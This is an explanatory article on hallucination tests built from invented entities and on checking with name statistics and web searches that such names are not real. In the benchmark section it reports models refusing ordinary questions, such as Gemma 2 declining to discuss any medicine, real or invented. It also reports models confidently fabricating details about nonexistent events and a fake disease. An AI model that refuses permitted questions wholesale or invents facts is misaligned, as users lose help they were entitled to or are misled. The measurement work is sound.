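# Checking that invented test entities do not exist

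## What a test with invented entities measures and what "does not exist" means

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, sometimes confidently describe court cases, papers and other things that do not exist. Researchers usually call this hallucination. One way to measure it is to make something up, ask a model about it as if it were real, and check whether the answer also treats it as real. The made-up thing, which may be a person, company, law, species or event, is an *invented entity*, and the question about it is a *probe*.

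In *PHANTOMBENCH*, a collection of more than 60,000 invented terms and names, Jung and Gonen (2026) asked several models for the location of the "Delta Air train crash", an event whose name they had spliced together from pieces of real ones. Google's Gemma 3 12B fabricated an answer, placing the crash in North Tarrytown, New York, and giving it a second name, the "North Tarrytown train disaster". Alibaba's Qwen 3 8B abstained, replying that there did not appear to be a well-documented event of that name. An *abstention* is an answer that declines to describe the entity, expresses ignorance of it or doubts that it exists.

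The two are harder to separate than the example suggests. After its disclaimer, Qwen mentioned a Delta plane supposedly grounded in 2017 by a train derailment near the Atlanta airport. Jung and Gonen read 64 abstentions by hand and found that 17.2% contained false or made-up information about a related matter. The test still counts such answers as abstentions because they do not describe the invented thing itself. It also counts answers that ask for more context, point out a problem with the question, or answer a corrected version of it. *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test built on questions about real entities, defines abstention more narrowly, as expressing uncertainty and not answering for lack of knowledge.

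### The fabrication rate and its missing answer key

The *fabrication rate* is the share of probes on which the model does not abstain. With N probes, and r_i standing for the model's answer to the i-th one, it is

$$F = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\,r_i \text{ is not an abstention}\,]$$

where the bracketed term equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not. A model that describes 60 out of 200 invented entities has a fabrication rate of 30%.

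*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a set of hallucination tests, reports the same quantity as the "false acceptance rate". Average rates for its 13 models, all from 2024 or earlier, ranged from 6.88% for the largest Llama 3.1 model to 86.36% for Mistral 7B. The wording of the question also matters a good deal. Six models that Jung and Gonen tested on their whole collection were wrong 16.2% of the time when asked whether the thing existed, and 33.4% of the time when asked what it meant. Only the second kind of question assumes that the entity exists, as a probe in the strict sense does.

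A low fabrication rate does not prove good judgement, since a model that refuses every question scores zero. Google's Gemma 2 models scored 0.00% on the invented medicines of Bang and colleagues because they would not discuss any medicine, real or invented. In *KGHaluBench*, GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half of the questions. The fabrication rate should therefore be reported with how often the same model abstains on questions about real things.

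Testers like the method because it needs no answer key. To grade a model on real subjects, somebody has to know the right answer to every question, and two other parts of Bang and colleagues' benchmark show how hard this is. One consists of 5,000 short questions and answers that a language model wrote from Wikipedia pages. Human annotators had to check a sample of 250, and found 97.2% of the answers correct. The other part asks for answers of a paragraph or more. Software must break each answer into single claims, find relevant Wikipedia passages for each claim and decide whether they support it. Its decisions agreed with human ones only 76.8% of the time.

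When the entities are invented, the only thing to decide about each answer is whether the model abstained. A second language model can usually judge this correctly. The judge in Bang and colleagues' test agreed with human readers on 94.77% of 440 answers. Nobody has to check what the tested model said about the invented "Delta Air train crash", because any information about a nonexistent thing is what Jung and Gonen call "hallucination by definition". Testers can also generate new names whenever the old ones leak into training text, whereas questions that need researched answers are much harder to replace.

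This convenience depends on the entity not existing, because the judge does not assess whether an answer is true. In Jung and Gonen's set-up, the judge's instructions describe the user's question as one about "a non-existing term", so a judge that follows them will mark down a correct description of a real thing. Some researchers introduce the premise earlier, when the questions are generated. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) used a language model to swap names from a fictional universe into real factual questions. The prompt included the statement "None of them exists in the real world", which gave the model no reason to check.

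A *collision* occurs when a supposedly invented entity turns out to be real. One of Bang and colleagues' example probes asks about a bookstore in Hong Kong named Storyhouse. If a bookseller there did trade under that name, a model that gave its correct address would count as fabricating, while a model that declined to answer because it had no information about the shop would get credit for caution.

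### Three meanings of "does not exist"

So testers need to know that their entities do not exist, which can mean at least three things: nothing in the world has the name, the name is absent from the model's training text, or the name belongs to something that exists only in fiction. A name can meet one of these conditions and fail another.

The difference matters because of what hallucination is. Bang and colleagues define it as inconsistency with the model's training text or with what the user supplied in the conversation. They separate it from *factuality*, which is the correctness of an answer measured against the world. For example, a model whose training text ends in September 2023 is asked at the end of 2024 about the latest Summer Olympics, and it names the Tokyo games of 2021. The answer is wrong, since Paris had hosted the games in 2024, but it is consistent with the training text,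 so it is a failure of factuality and not a hallucination. Two widely used surveys that Bang and colleagues cite do count contradictions of real-world fact as hallucinations. The definition from Bang and colleagues has the advantage that it depends only on whether the model had grounds for what it said, which is what a test with invented entities tries to find out.

On this definition, a tester wants an entity that is absent from the model's training text. But developers rarely publish that text, and it differs from model to model. Bang and colleagues give this variation as their reason for asking about things that do not exist anywhere. The reasoning is that if a thing does not exist, nobody has written about it, so no model has been trained on text about it. This inference is sensible and probably holds for most names, but it can fail in either direction.

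Bixonimania is the best-known case of a name that appears in published text but refers to nothing real. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team invented it as a disease, supposedly caused by screens, that gives people sore eyes and discoloured eyelids. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, the team began publishing two blog posts and two preprints, which are papers that have not been peer-reviewed, in early 2024. One preprint stated that the whole paper was made up. In April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini attributed it to blue light. A peer-reviewed article later cited the fake work. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström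 says that this citation made the chatbots treat the condition as even more credible.

No condition called bixonimania exists, so a tester who checked only for a real condition would accept the name as a test entity. But a model that describes it may be repeating false text from a source. That is dangerous in a medical setting, but it is a different fault from inventing details. The models had a source, either in their training data or on the web. Osmanovic Thunström presents the episode as a lesson about training data, but at most a few months separated the first posts from the April answers, and a chatbot with a live web connection could have found the posts without being trained on them.

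Conversely, a real thing may be missing from the model's training text. A shop may have opened after the model's *training cutoff*, the date after which its training text contains little or nothing, or it may be so small that no web page mentions it. If a model without web access describes the shop's "unique collections", it has made them up, even though the shop is real. Some of its guesses may be right, but it has still hallucinated by Bang and colleagues' definition, and the probe has worked as intended. For a model working from memory, a collision with a real thing therefore spoils the test only if that thing appears in the training text.

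Famous fictional names need separate treatment because they refer to nothing real but appear often in text. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes fictional statements from synthetic ones. One fictional statement places Bikini Bottom, the home of the cartoon character SpongeBob SquarePants, in the Pacific Ocean. The synthetic statements use names such as Norminsk, generated to overlap as little as possible with text a model might have been trained on. The study had 21 models judge true statements, with and without a preceding batch of fictional or synthetic statements presented as true. The synthetic batches generally led the models to withdraw more of the true statements they had previously accepted, often more than half. The experiment measures the stability of judgements rather than fabrication,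 so it cannot show how much a fictional name would shift a fabrication rate, but it does give a reason not to treat Bikini Bottom and Norminsk as interchangeable test items.

Fictional names also make scoring awkward. Asked about the city of Bikini Bottom, a well-informed model will explain that it is not a real place but an undersea town in a cartoon, and will give true details about it. That answer fails under the strict rule that any information is a fabrication, but passes under the instructions that Jung and Gonen gave their judge, under which an answer fails only if it treats the term as existing.

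For a tester working with a model that has no web search, the meaning that matters is absence from the training text, since the model has nothing else to draw on. A March 2025 study on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread points the same way. Researchers traced internal signals in the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku and found connections suggesting that the model treats a name as unknown by default, and that signals for familiar entities switch this default off. If that is right, whether the model describes an entity depends on whether the name was in its training text, and it handles a real company missing from that text the same way as an invented one.

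If a model can search the web, choosing an entity newer than its training cutoff hardly protects the test, so the entity must not exist at all. A shop that opened last month is a fair test for a model working from memory but a bad one for a model that can find the shop's website. Jung and Gonen noticed that search often helps commercial chatbots abstain on invented names, probably because the search returns nothing, and that help disappears once there is something to find. A hoax with a few convincing web pages can therefore spoil the test as thoroughly as a real shop, since the model can check whether something exists only through web pages.

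### Two ways a check can err

Testers check whether their invented entities already exist. Bang and colleagues searched a taxonomic database for their invented species and the web for their invented businesses, and Jung and Gonen searched a very large text collection. Any such check can fail in two ways.

In a *missed match*, the check finds nothing although the entity is real, so the tester unknowingly keeps a contaminated item. In a *false match*, the check returns a hit although no real entity of the intended kind has the name. For example, a search for an invented bookstore might turn up a short story with that title, leading the tester to discard a good item.

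The second error, discarding a sound name, could bias the test, though it seems much less serious than the first because software can easily generate replacements. The names that a strict check removes are unlikely to be a random sample. Plausible names made of ordinary words are the most likely to turn up somewhere, so discarding them leaves the odder ones behind. The kind of name makes a large difference to the result. In tests by Bang and colleagues, GPT-4o accepted 65.89% of the names made by recombining those of real species and medicines, but only 18.74% of the names of businesses, events and products generated by language models. The two sets also differ in subject matter, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of filtering.

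Both errors are defined by whether the entity really exists, which occasionally gives an odd result. A web search for bixonimania returns plenty of pages, and all count as false matches because the disease is not real, yet a tester would still be right to drop the name.

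## How invented names turn out to be real

On 12 July 1908, the British newspaper *Sunday Chronicle* published a satirical sketch set at a French seaside resort. One of its characters was Artemus Jones, a churchwarden from Peckham who had gone to France with a woman who was not his wife. The writer and the editor both believed that Jones was fictitious. A real Artemus Jones, a barrister, sued for libel, and friends of his testified that they had thought the article was about him. The jury awarded him £1,750. The newspaper's owners appealed twice and lost both times, the second time in the House of Lords (*Hulton & Co. v. Jones*, 1909, usually cited by its 1910 law report). Frank Price Jones (2001), in the *Dictionary of Welsh Biography*, says this case led to the familiar note in novels that all the characters are fictitious.

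The arguments in court suggest two ways an invented name can turn out to be real. According to the transcript *Hulton Co v Jones* (2007), the newspaper's counsel said that the writer had picked the name to avoid libelling anyone, and that nobody could know "every combination of names in the directory". That would make the match pure chance. Counsel for Jones replied that the newspaper's office had known his name from 1892 to 1904 and that he had written signed articles for it, but accepted that the writer and the editor had not known of him. Still, people can remember a name after forgetting whose it was, and a writer who wants an unusual name may come up with one seen in print years before. The evidence doesn't settle whether the match came from chance or memory.

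In tests of language models, an invented name that matches a real one is more likely to spoil a probe if a language model supplied it from memory than if the match is a coincidence. A name that matches by chance will usually belong to somebody too obscure to appear in the tested model's training text, so the probe still works. A name supplied from memory was in the training text of the model that produced it, and the tested model may well have trained on the same text.

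### Why plausible names are risky

Testers need believable names, since a model could reject a string of random letters without knowing anything about the subject. They invent these names by copying the patterns of real ones. "Serum neurostatin" sounds like a blood test because "serum", "neuro-" and "-statin" all occur in real medical terms. But people who name real things follow the same patterns, so the more natural an invented name sounds, the more likely somebody has already used it.

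Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, measured something close to this trade-off while studying language models' tendency to reuse the same few character names. They had 20 models write stories and looked up the characters' first names in official lists, such as the US Social Security Administration's for stories in English. When the models chose freely, 52.2% of the English first names were on the list. When each model was told to avoid its own 20 most frequent names, the share fell to 20.2%. In German it fell from 42.7% to 8.7%. The models had turned to names like Hemlock and Zorvath. With a vaguer instruction to avoid clichéd names, 45.6% of the English names were still on the list.

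Mozo Quesada and colleagues use the share of listed names to measure naturalness. For a tester who wants people who do not exist, the same share is a rough measure of risk. It is rough because a real first name may never have been paired with a particular surname, and an odd first name, such as Artemus, does not guarantee that no real person has the full name.

### A thousand invented terms and 210 search hits

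Uluoglakci and Taskaya Temizel (2024), in *HypoTermQA*, counted how many of their invented names already appeared on the web. They asked OpenAI's GPT-3.5 for the 20 most popular topics on the internet, and for 50 "hypothetical terms consisting of multiple common words" on each. One term was "Turbo-jump dribble", supposedly a basketball technique. They searched Google for each of the 1,000 terms in quotation marks, to match the exact phrase, and discarded every term that returned any results.

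GPT-3.5 had instructions to invent terms, but Uluoglakci and Taskaya Temizel write that it "often generated valid terms" instead. Removing those left 790 terms. At least one topic kept all 50 of its terms, while another kept only 24. Six more terms were dropped because there were too few similar real terms to pair them with. The remaining 784 were used to create 19,508 questions, a third of which asked about an invented term.

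Uluoglakci and Taskaya Temizel discarded 21% of the terms because a search found them, but some of those terms may not be real. A quoted search matches any page where the words appear side by side, so a sentence about smoke folding around a chimney would eliminate an invented cooking technique called "smoke folding". The prompt asked for common words, which probably made such false matches more frequent. The search can also miss real terms, since a technique known only to a few coaches may not appear on any page that Google has indexed. They say that their checks "do not confirm ontological existence". The true share of real terms among the 1,000 could be well below 21%, or somewhat above it.

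The count also comes from only one early model and one prompt. A newer model might be better at avoiding real names, or it might have memorized more obscure ones and output them as new. We can't tell which from the 2024 figure.

### How many people share an invented name

For people, a tester can estimate the risk before searching at all. If first names and surnames combine at random, the expected number of people with a given full name is

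$$E = N \times a \times b$$

where N is the population, a is the share of people who have the first name and b is the share who have the surname. Take a population of 340 million, about that of the United States, a first name that 0.2% of people have and a surname that 0.05% have. The expected number of people with both is 340 million × 0.002 × 0.0005, which is 340.

Common men's names are riskier than common women's names. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *List of Top 15 Last Names in the United States* (2026), 16% of men have one of the ten most common male names, while just under 8% of women have one of the ten most common female names. A top-ten male name therefore belongs to 1.6% of men on average. Combined with the surname from the example, it matches about 1,360 people, while a top-ten female name matches fewer than 680.

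To make a match unlikely, a tester has to choose much rarer names. Still assuming that first names and surnames combine at random, the chance that at least one person has the full name is about 1 − e^(−E), where E is the expected number of people with it, so even an expected number of 1 means a 63% chance of a match. To get the chance down to 1%, the tester would need roughly a first name with 1,000 bearers and a surname with 3,400. Names that rare may begin to look invented, which brings back the original problem.

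A surname that looks invented may be real. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Frequently Occurring First Names and Last Names in the 2020 Census* covers the 156,621 surnames that at least 100 people have. The census recorded 7.8 million different surnames, according to a news report in The Journal, so about 98% of them are too rare for that list. Some of those are probably misspellings, but a surname's absence from the list shows only that fewer than 100 people in the country have it.

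The formula's main weakness is that names do not combine at random. Hot Air's *Why aren't there more John Smiths in the U.S.?* (2013) discusses why John Smiths are rarer than multiplication predicts, although Smith goes with James and Charles more often than chance would suggest. Multiplication can also predict far too few people, especially when both names are common in the same community. If everybody who has either name belongs to a group making up a fifth of the population, the expected number is five times as high, and the 340 people in the example become 1,700. Testers who match a Spanish first name with a Spanish surname to make a person believable are choosing this kind of pair.

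Most probes about people give more than a name, which helps a good deal. If one person in 300 has the occupation mentioned, only about one of the 340 will have it, and adding an employer makes a complete match very unlikely. But confusion doesn't always require a complete match. The *Sunday Chronicle*'s counsel protested that none of the facts about the fictional Jones were true of the real one, yet the real Jones's friends still recognised him. A language model might likewise respond to an invented professor with facts about a real person of that name.

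### Stock names

The calculation so far assumes that the tester picks a name at random, but names from a language model are far from random. In *AI Names*, Voss asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 a hundred times to name a software developer in a novel, and it answered "Marcus Chen" every time. When asked a hundred times to name a woman living in York, it gave 15 different surnames, but the first name was always Eleanor.

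Other models overuse other names. *The Ghost Couple* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) used 30 prompts asking for a fictional expert. Elena Vasquez appeared in about two-thirds of the answers from Claude Sonnet 4, released in May 2025, and Aris Thorne in 93% of those from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The pattern changes between versions, and Elena Vasquez appeared in only 6% of answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6. A tester who collects 200 invented experts from one model may therefore have far fewer than 200 independent names, and if one of them belongs to a real expert, that collision can recur throughout the set.

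Brzozowski and Chung say that real people named Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen "certainly exist". They looked for people with these names in the fields and at the institutions listed in the suspicious web pages and papers. They found none, but they cannot rule out that some of the names belong to real researchers. The names have also spread through published text. On Zenodo, a repository for research papers, they found 1,655 records that cited nonexistent journals and had false publication dates. Elena Vasquez was the most frequent author, with 77 papers. A search for an invented Dr Vasquez could therefore return both real people unrelated to the probe and papers by an author who does not exist.

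It is only partly clear where stock names come from. *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (2026) examined a recurring character in AI-written stories, a lighthouse keeper named Elias, by searching the training data of the open model OLMo 3. Only about 3,053 of the 78,958 stories in its later training stage contained Elias or one of ten other telltale words, yet these stories disproportionately influenced what the model wrote. So a name that a model uses repeatedly may come from a small part of its training text, and a name that is rare in that text is not necessarily new.

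*The Drill-Down and Fabricate Test (DDFT)* (Baxi, 2025) describes a test in which an interviewer questions a model about a concept, such as natural selection, over five turns and introduces something invented in the fourth. GPT-5.1 generated the invented items, and Baxi checked each one by personal review and a search of Google Scholar, which indexes academic publications. One item was "Professor Eleanor Vance of the Zurich Institute for Theoretical Biology". Eleanor Vance is also the main character of *The Haunting of Hill House*, Shirley Jackson's 1959 novel.

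This doesn't count as a collision, because the woman in the novel is neither a professor nor real. It also doesn't show that GPT-5.1 took the name from the novel. Claude named the protagonist Eleanor Voss in 5 out of 100 requests, and it often used Vance as a surname for spaceship pilots, so "Eleanor" and "Vance" may simply be common choices that sometimes occur together. The example does show that the wording of a search matters a lot. A search for the professor and her institute will probably find nothing, but a search for "Eleanor Vance" alone should find the novel.

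### What an empty search proves

The probability that an entity is real even though a search found nothing depends on two numbers. The first, p, is the share of real entities among the candidates before the search. The second, s, is the search's *sensitivity*, the share of those real entities that it detects.

The search misses a fraction 1 − s of the real candidates, so p(1 − s) of all candidates are real and yield no result. If there are no false matches, the candidates that do not exist, a share of 1 − p, yield no result either. The probability that a candidate is real when the search has found nothing is the first quantity divided by the sum of the two:

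$$P(\text{real} \mid \text{nothing found}) = \frac{p(1-s)}{p(1-s) + (1-p)}$$

Suppose 210 of 1,000 candidates are real and the search has a sensitivity of 90%. The search catches 189 of the real ones and misses 21. The tester keeps these 21 along with the 790 candidates that do not exist, so 21 of the 811 entities in the test, or 2.6%, are real. This proportion is the *residual collision share*.

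These numbers resemble those of *HypoTermQA*, but there 210 was the number of hits, and the number of real terms is unknown. If all the hits were real things and the search had a sensitivity of 90%, GPT-3.5 produced about 233 real terms, and about 23 of the 790 terms that had no hits (3.0%) are real. If only a third of the hits were real things, about 8 of the 790 (1.0%) are real.

The result depends as much on the candidates as on the search:

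| Share of real entities before the search | Left after a search with 50% sensitivity | Left after 90% | Left after 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 5% | 2.6% | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| 21% | 11.7% | 2.6% | 0.3% |
| 90% | 81.8% | 47.4% | 8.3% |

If 5% of the candidates are real and a search misses half of all real entities, 2.6% of the candidates it doesn't find are real. A much better search gives the same result when 21% of the candidates are real. Inventing names that are less likely to be real can therefore make up for poor checking. The bottom row is relevant to personal names. When the expected number of people with a name is 340, somebody almost certainly has it, and an empty search means only that the search missed them. An empty search is better evidence that no professor of that name works at the institute in the probe, because such a professor was unlikely to exist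 in the first place.

False matches make little difference to the share of remaining candidates that are real. If the search also eliminates a tenth of the candidates that do not exist, the tester keeps 711 of them and the same 21 real ones, which raises the share from 2.6% to 2.9%.

The harder problem is that testers rarely know s. They can estimate it by running the same search on entities they know to be real, but the estimate depends heavily on which entities they choose. A search that finds all of a hundred famous companies may still miss most small shops, and an invented shop name is more likely to match a small shop than a famous company.

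### What a second check adds

A tester can run a second check on the names that passed the first. Suppose it detects 80% of real entities and its misses are independent of the first check's. It then catches about 17 of the 21 real entities that remained in the example. That leaves roughly 4 among 794 names, and the residual collision share falls from 2.6% to 0.5%.

Checks are seldom that independent. A business with no website is hard to find with any search engine, and an unpublished researcher is missing from every index of publications. If the second check still detects 80% of the original 210 real entities (168), but the first search had already caught 163 of these, the second check removes only 5 more. That leaves 16 real entities among 806, or 2.0%, which is hardly better than before.

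The number that counts is therefore the second check's sensitivity to the entities that the first one missed. If this is t, the formula becomes

$$P(\text{real} \mid \text{nothing found twice}) = \frac{p(1-s)(1-t)}{p(1-s)(1-t) + (1-p)}$$

In the independent case t is 80%, and in the other it is 5 out of 21, or about 24%. A tester who assumes the checks are independent and multiplies their two advertised sensitivities will be overconfident in the test set.

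The *Sunday Chronicle* had, in effect, made two checks of this kind. Neither the writer nor the editor recognised the name Artemus Jones, and the second check added little to the first. The managing director, Edward Hulton, could have caught the collision. He admitted that he remembered the real Jones well and that the name in the article had rather surprised him. Baxi's two checks differ somewhat more, since Google Scholar covers many researchers whom one person has never heard of, but both are likely to miss a lecturer who has published nothing. For an invented bookshop, adding a company register to a Google search would probably help more than adding another search engine, because a shop can register as a company without ever having a web page.

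## Searching the web for an invented name

*HalluLens* includes 1,950 invented names that its makers checked with a web search. For this part of the test, called GeneratedEntities, Bang and colleagues asked language models to make up businesses, events and product brands. They specified 6 types of business, such as restaurants and bars, 6 types of event, such as natural disasters, and 25 types of product. For variety, they set the businesses in 90 cities and the events in 90 countries. Two models proposed names and a third combined them. Llama 3.1 405B, GPT-4o and Mistral Nemo took turns in these roles, producing three sets of 650 names. Using several models mattered because the results depended on which one had invented the names. Mistral Nemo's lowest fabrication rate, still 74.62%, was on its own names.

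Bang and colleagues then screened the names through the Brave Search API, which lets a program query Brave's search engine. They describe the screening in one sentence, and the only hint of a decision rule is the phrase "whether any names found in search results". They don't say whether the queries put the name in quotation marks or mentioned the city, how many results the program examined, what counted as finding a name, or how many names it removed. Without that last number, nobody can estimate how many real things the models had proposed, or how many are likely to remain among the names the search didn't find.

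The rule seems to have been fairly lenient, because "Storyhouse", the supposed bookstore in Hong Kong, passed it. The name joins two very common words, so it almost certainly appears on some web page, and a rule that rejected every name found on any page should have removed it. Perhaps the query also included the city or the word "bookstore", or the program required more evidence than a page containing the name before rejecting it.

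### Choosing the query

A tester checking Storyhouse could start by searching for the name alone in quotation marks. According to Google's *How we're improving search results when you use quotes* (2022), quotation marks restrict the results to pages with exactly those words, while an ordinary search also looks for related terms. If the quoted name finds nothing, adding the city should not help, since extra words only narrow a search. If it finds hundreds of pages, the tester needs the extra words to pick out the relevant ones.

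Variants of the name need their own queries:

| Query | What it can find | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| "Storyhouse" | Any indexed page with the name | The shop itself, if namesakes fill the first pages of results |
| "Storyhouse" bookstore "Hong Kong" | Pages about the intended shop | Pages that call it a café or give only a street |
| "Story House" "Hong Kong" | The same name written as two words | Pages that write it as one word |
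| "Storyhouse" 書店 香港 | Chinese pages that keep the English name (the added words mean "bookshop" and "Hong Kong") | Pages that use only a Chinese name |

Google treats some punctuation as a space, so a search for "story house" should also find "story-house", but probably not "storyhouse". People's names need variants too, such as initials, a missing accent or the surname first.

A list of alternative spellings does not solve the problem shown in the last row of the table. If a tester invents a Brazilian flood and gives it an English name, a search for that name will not find Portuguese reports of a real flood. The tester has to translate the description into Portuguese and search for that. This matters for a set like GeneratedEntities, which has events in 90 countries.

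Search engines can filter by language and country, but adding filters can make an empty result less informative. Brave's *Search operators* describes the engine's quotation marks and filters as experimental and warns that very restrictive combinations may return nothing. Running the same kind of query for a real bookshop of similar size in the same city shows whether the filters are too strict.

Invented shop names are harder to check because Google's quotation marks do not work in the box of local results that appears with a map, where a small shop is most likely to show up. A tester checking by hand should look at the map listings separately. A program that used Google's interface for web and image results would probably not have retrieved those listings.

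### Counting hits or reading them

The simplest rule is to reject a name if the search returns any hit. Uluoglakci and Taskaya Temizel applied this rule to their thousand terms. In *MemoReason* (2026), a test of how a model's memory affects its reasoning about supplied documents, the AI agent that invents the names must likewise reject any candidate that appears on Wikipedia or in a web search.

The alternative is to read the hits and reject a name only if one of them is about a matching entity. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026), a study of changing what models believe, reports a check of this kind. The researchers searched for each of their made-up entities, and none "corresponded to matching entities". Their final set had 47 entities, few enough for a person to look at every result. That would be impractical for the 60,000 names in *PHANTOMBENCH*, and Jung and Gonen themselves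 suggest search interfaces only for smaller sets.

A checker can apply a strict rule using the number of results, without opening any pages, but this number is known to be unreliable. *A difference of a factor of 70,000 between hit counts and results* (Davis, 2015) describes a Google search for the quoted words "it is you who are mad" on 1 January 2015. Google reported about 2,840,000 results but returned only 40. When Davis repeated the search 18 days later, Google reported about 119,000 and returned 28.

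Either 40 pages or two million would disqualify an invented name, so an inaccurate count hardly matters unless Google reports zero when pages exist. Davis did not test whether that happens. Still, Uluoglakci and Taskaya Temizel relied on Google's figure for total results, and a program can easily look at the list of results instead. People searching by hand may no longer see a figure. Google moved it behind a "Tools" button in May 2024, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Number Of Search Results Dropped Google Search Results Page (Hidden Under Tools)* (2024), and by November it had disappeared for some users.

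The main drawback of the strict rule is false matches. Some are chance sequences of words. Because Google treats commas as spaces, a search for "Turbo-jump dribble", a term in *HypoTermQA*, would match a list of video-game controls that read "turbo, jump, dribble". If the phrase isn't visible on a matching page, the engine hasn't necessarily made a mistake. Google also searches image descriptions, web addresses and text that appears only after a click, and the page may have changed since Google last visited it.

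Other hits are about real things of the wrong kind, such as a theatre company called Storyhouse. The tester can usually judge these quickly by reading them. Machine-written pages, such as the Zenodo papers under the name Elena Vasquez, are harder to judge because nothing in the search result shows that the author does not exist. The tester should probably drop the name anyway, as with bixonimania.

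Publishing a test can also create false matches for its invented names. Bang and colleagues printed "Storyhouse" and "JetPrintIMIO" in their paper, so anyone who repeats the search now may find the paper. These hits should not count against the original check, but they are a reason to worry about reusing the names.

The better rule depends mostly on how easily the tester can replace a name. The strict rule is a sensible default for fictional gadgets, but it doesn't work for people because almost every believable full name appears somewhere on the web. For an invented professor, the tester has to read the search results and look for somebody with the same field or employer.

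*MemoReason* avoids this problem by forbidding its agent to use ordinary first names, surnames or city names. The names should be plausible "while still looking clearly invented". Such names suit a test in which the model reads a document about the fictional person, but not a test of fabrication, which needs believable names.

Reading the hits takes little time because only names with hits need it. At one minute per term, reading the hits for the 210 terms that *HypoTermQA* discarded would take three and a half hours. This could have rescued good terms, but it would also have introduced new errors, since a hurried reader may dismiss a page about a real but obscure basketball move and treat the name as invented.

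### Real things that a search does not find

A web search can yield no usable pages even for a name that people have used. Zhao, Goyal and colleagues (2024), in *WILDHALLUCINATIONS*, extracted names from one million conversations between users and chatbots. They removed names with several meanings, searched Google for each remaining name and collected the top ten results. They then discarded invalid addresses and pages behind paywalls. Some names had no pages left, so they dropped those names and kept 7,917.

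Users often ask chatbots for fiction, so they may have invented some of the dropped names. But others were probably real, and a tester using the same procedure to look for collisions would have declared them nonexistent. The procedure made this more likely by discarding pages that the program could not read. A tester should count a search result behind a paywall as a hit and keep its title and description. On average, only about six pages per name remained after cleaning, so the discarded pages could matter quite often.

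Searching Wikipedia alone is a poor check, because the collected pages included no Wikipedia article for 52% of the surviving names. The set includes the Jeyam Driving School, which is close to what a tester might invent. Zhao and colleagues inspected the pages for 100 of the names and found relevant ones every time, but they had already removed the names with no usable pages, so this does not mean that a Google search finds everything.

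Search engines can only find what they have indexed. They generally cannot access pages behind a login, so a club that organises itself in a private group may leave no trace. They also cover some countries better than others. *Estimating search engine index size variability* (van den Bosch, Bogers and de Kunder, 2016) summarises a study of how three search engines covered commercial websites from the United States, China, Taiwan and Singapore. American sites had a strong advantage in all three, mostly because more pages linked to them. A bookshop in Hong Kong may well be at a similar disadvantage. It is therefore harder to confirm that an invented shop does not exist if it is set in a small town abroad than if it is set in Chicago.

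Using a second search engine should help. Van den Bosch and colleagues describe another study in which 85% of the top-ten results from three major engines appeared in only one of them. The other engines may have indexed those pages but ranked them lower. When a name appears on just three web pages, ranking hardly matters, so the benefit of a second engine depends on how much the indexes differ.

The date of the search also matters, because a search that finds nothing in March may find something in June even if nobody has published anything new. Van den Bosch and colleagues estimated the size of Google's and Bing's indexes from March 2006 to January 2015. They counted how often each of 28 words appeared in a sample of about 530,000 web pages and compared this with the number of hits the engines reported. If a word appears on half the pages in the sample and an engine reports a million hits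 for it, the estimated size of the index is two million pages. The estimates varied widely over the nine years, and they attribute much of this, if not all, to changes in how the engines index and rank pages. Since the estimates rely on reported hits, some of the variation may reflect changes in how the engines count hits rather than in which pages are available.

Finally, an engine that ignores or loosens quotation marks can rank a real match too low to be found. If it treats "Storyhouse" as a match for "story" and "house", the first ten results may all be about something more popular, and a program that reads only those ten will miss the shop. Reading further now takes more requests. Search Engine Journal's *Google modifies search results parameter affecting SEO tools* quotes a company that used to get 100 Google results with one request and, since September 2025, has needed ten.

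### Whether anybody can repeat the check

Search engines change, so a tester should record the date, the engine, the exact query with its filters, the number of results read, the titles and addresses of any hits, and the reason for keeping or rejecting the name. Others can then see what the search showed at the time. If a search returns nothing, the record should also confirm that the engine completed the search, because a program that treats an error message or an exceeded limit as "no results" can clear every name in the batch.

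Even a perfect record of a search does not let anyone repeat it if the interface has closed, and two of the three main interfaces have closed or are about to. *HypoTermQA* and *WILDHALLUCINATIONS* both used Google's interface for programs. Google says its *Custom Search JSON API* no longer accepts new customers and will shut down on 1 January 2027. As a replacement, Google's *Evolving Programmable Search Engine* offers searches of up to 50 websites, which is of little use for showing that a name appears nowhere on the web. Customers who need to search the whole web have to contact Google.

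Microsoft retired its Bing search APIs on 11 August 2025 and directs customers to a service that supplies web data to AI agents while they write their answers. A tester who wants to apply a fixed rule to a plain list of results may find this a poor substitute.

Brave's interface is still open, so the check on GeneratedEntities is the easiest of the three to repeat, if the code that Bang and colleagues published supplies the missing details. Brave's *Getting started* lists a price of $5 per 1,000 requests, with $5 of free credit a month. Four queries for each of the 1,950 names would cost $39 before the credit. An earlier plan included 2,000 free requests a month, twice as many as the credit now buys. The price is low. Relying on one company's index is a bigger obstacle, particularly for a test like *HalluLens*, which generates new names for each evaluation and so needs a new search each time.

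### Letting a language model do the searching

A language model with web access can choose queries, read the hits and decide whether a name is already in use, so it could check thousands of names. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) used Claude 4 Sonnet in this way to check people, organisations, places and other details in text written by models. The model was told to label each one "Supported", "Not Supported" or "Insufficient Information". The third label is useful for a collision check because an inconclusive search is different from one that gives good reason to think a thing does not exist.

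The best error rates come from a closely related task, checking whether the references in a paper are real. *HALLMARK* (2026) tested language models that could look up each reference in databases, with a limit of five lookups. The models flagged 97% to 99% of the faulty references, but also 43% to 48% of the correct ones. A program with fixed rules flagged 82% of the faulty references and only 5% of the correct ones.

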